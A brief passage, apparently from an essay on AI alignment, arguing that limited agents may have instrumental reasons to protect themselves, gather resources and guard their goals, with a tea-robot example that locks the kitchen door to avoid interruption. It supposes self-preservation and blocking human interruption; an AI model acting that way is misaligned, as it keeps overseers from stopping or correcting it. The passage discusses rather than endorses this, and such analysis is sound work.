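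Limits can reverse conclusions about how an agent will go about its task. A limited agent may have good reasons to protect itself, gather resources, guard its goal and work with others, but a perfect optimizer has no reason to do any of these. If someone asks for a cup of tea, a perfect optimizer produces it. A limited robot that cares only about the tea might lock the kitchen door so nobody can interrupt, or ask somebody where the teabags are.
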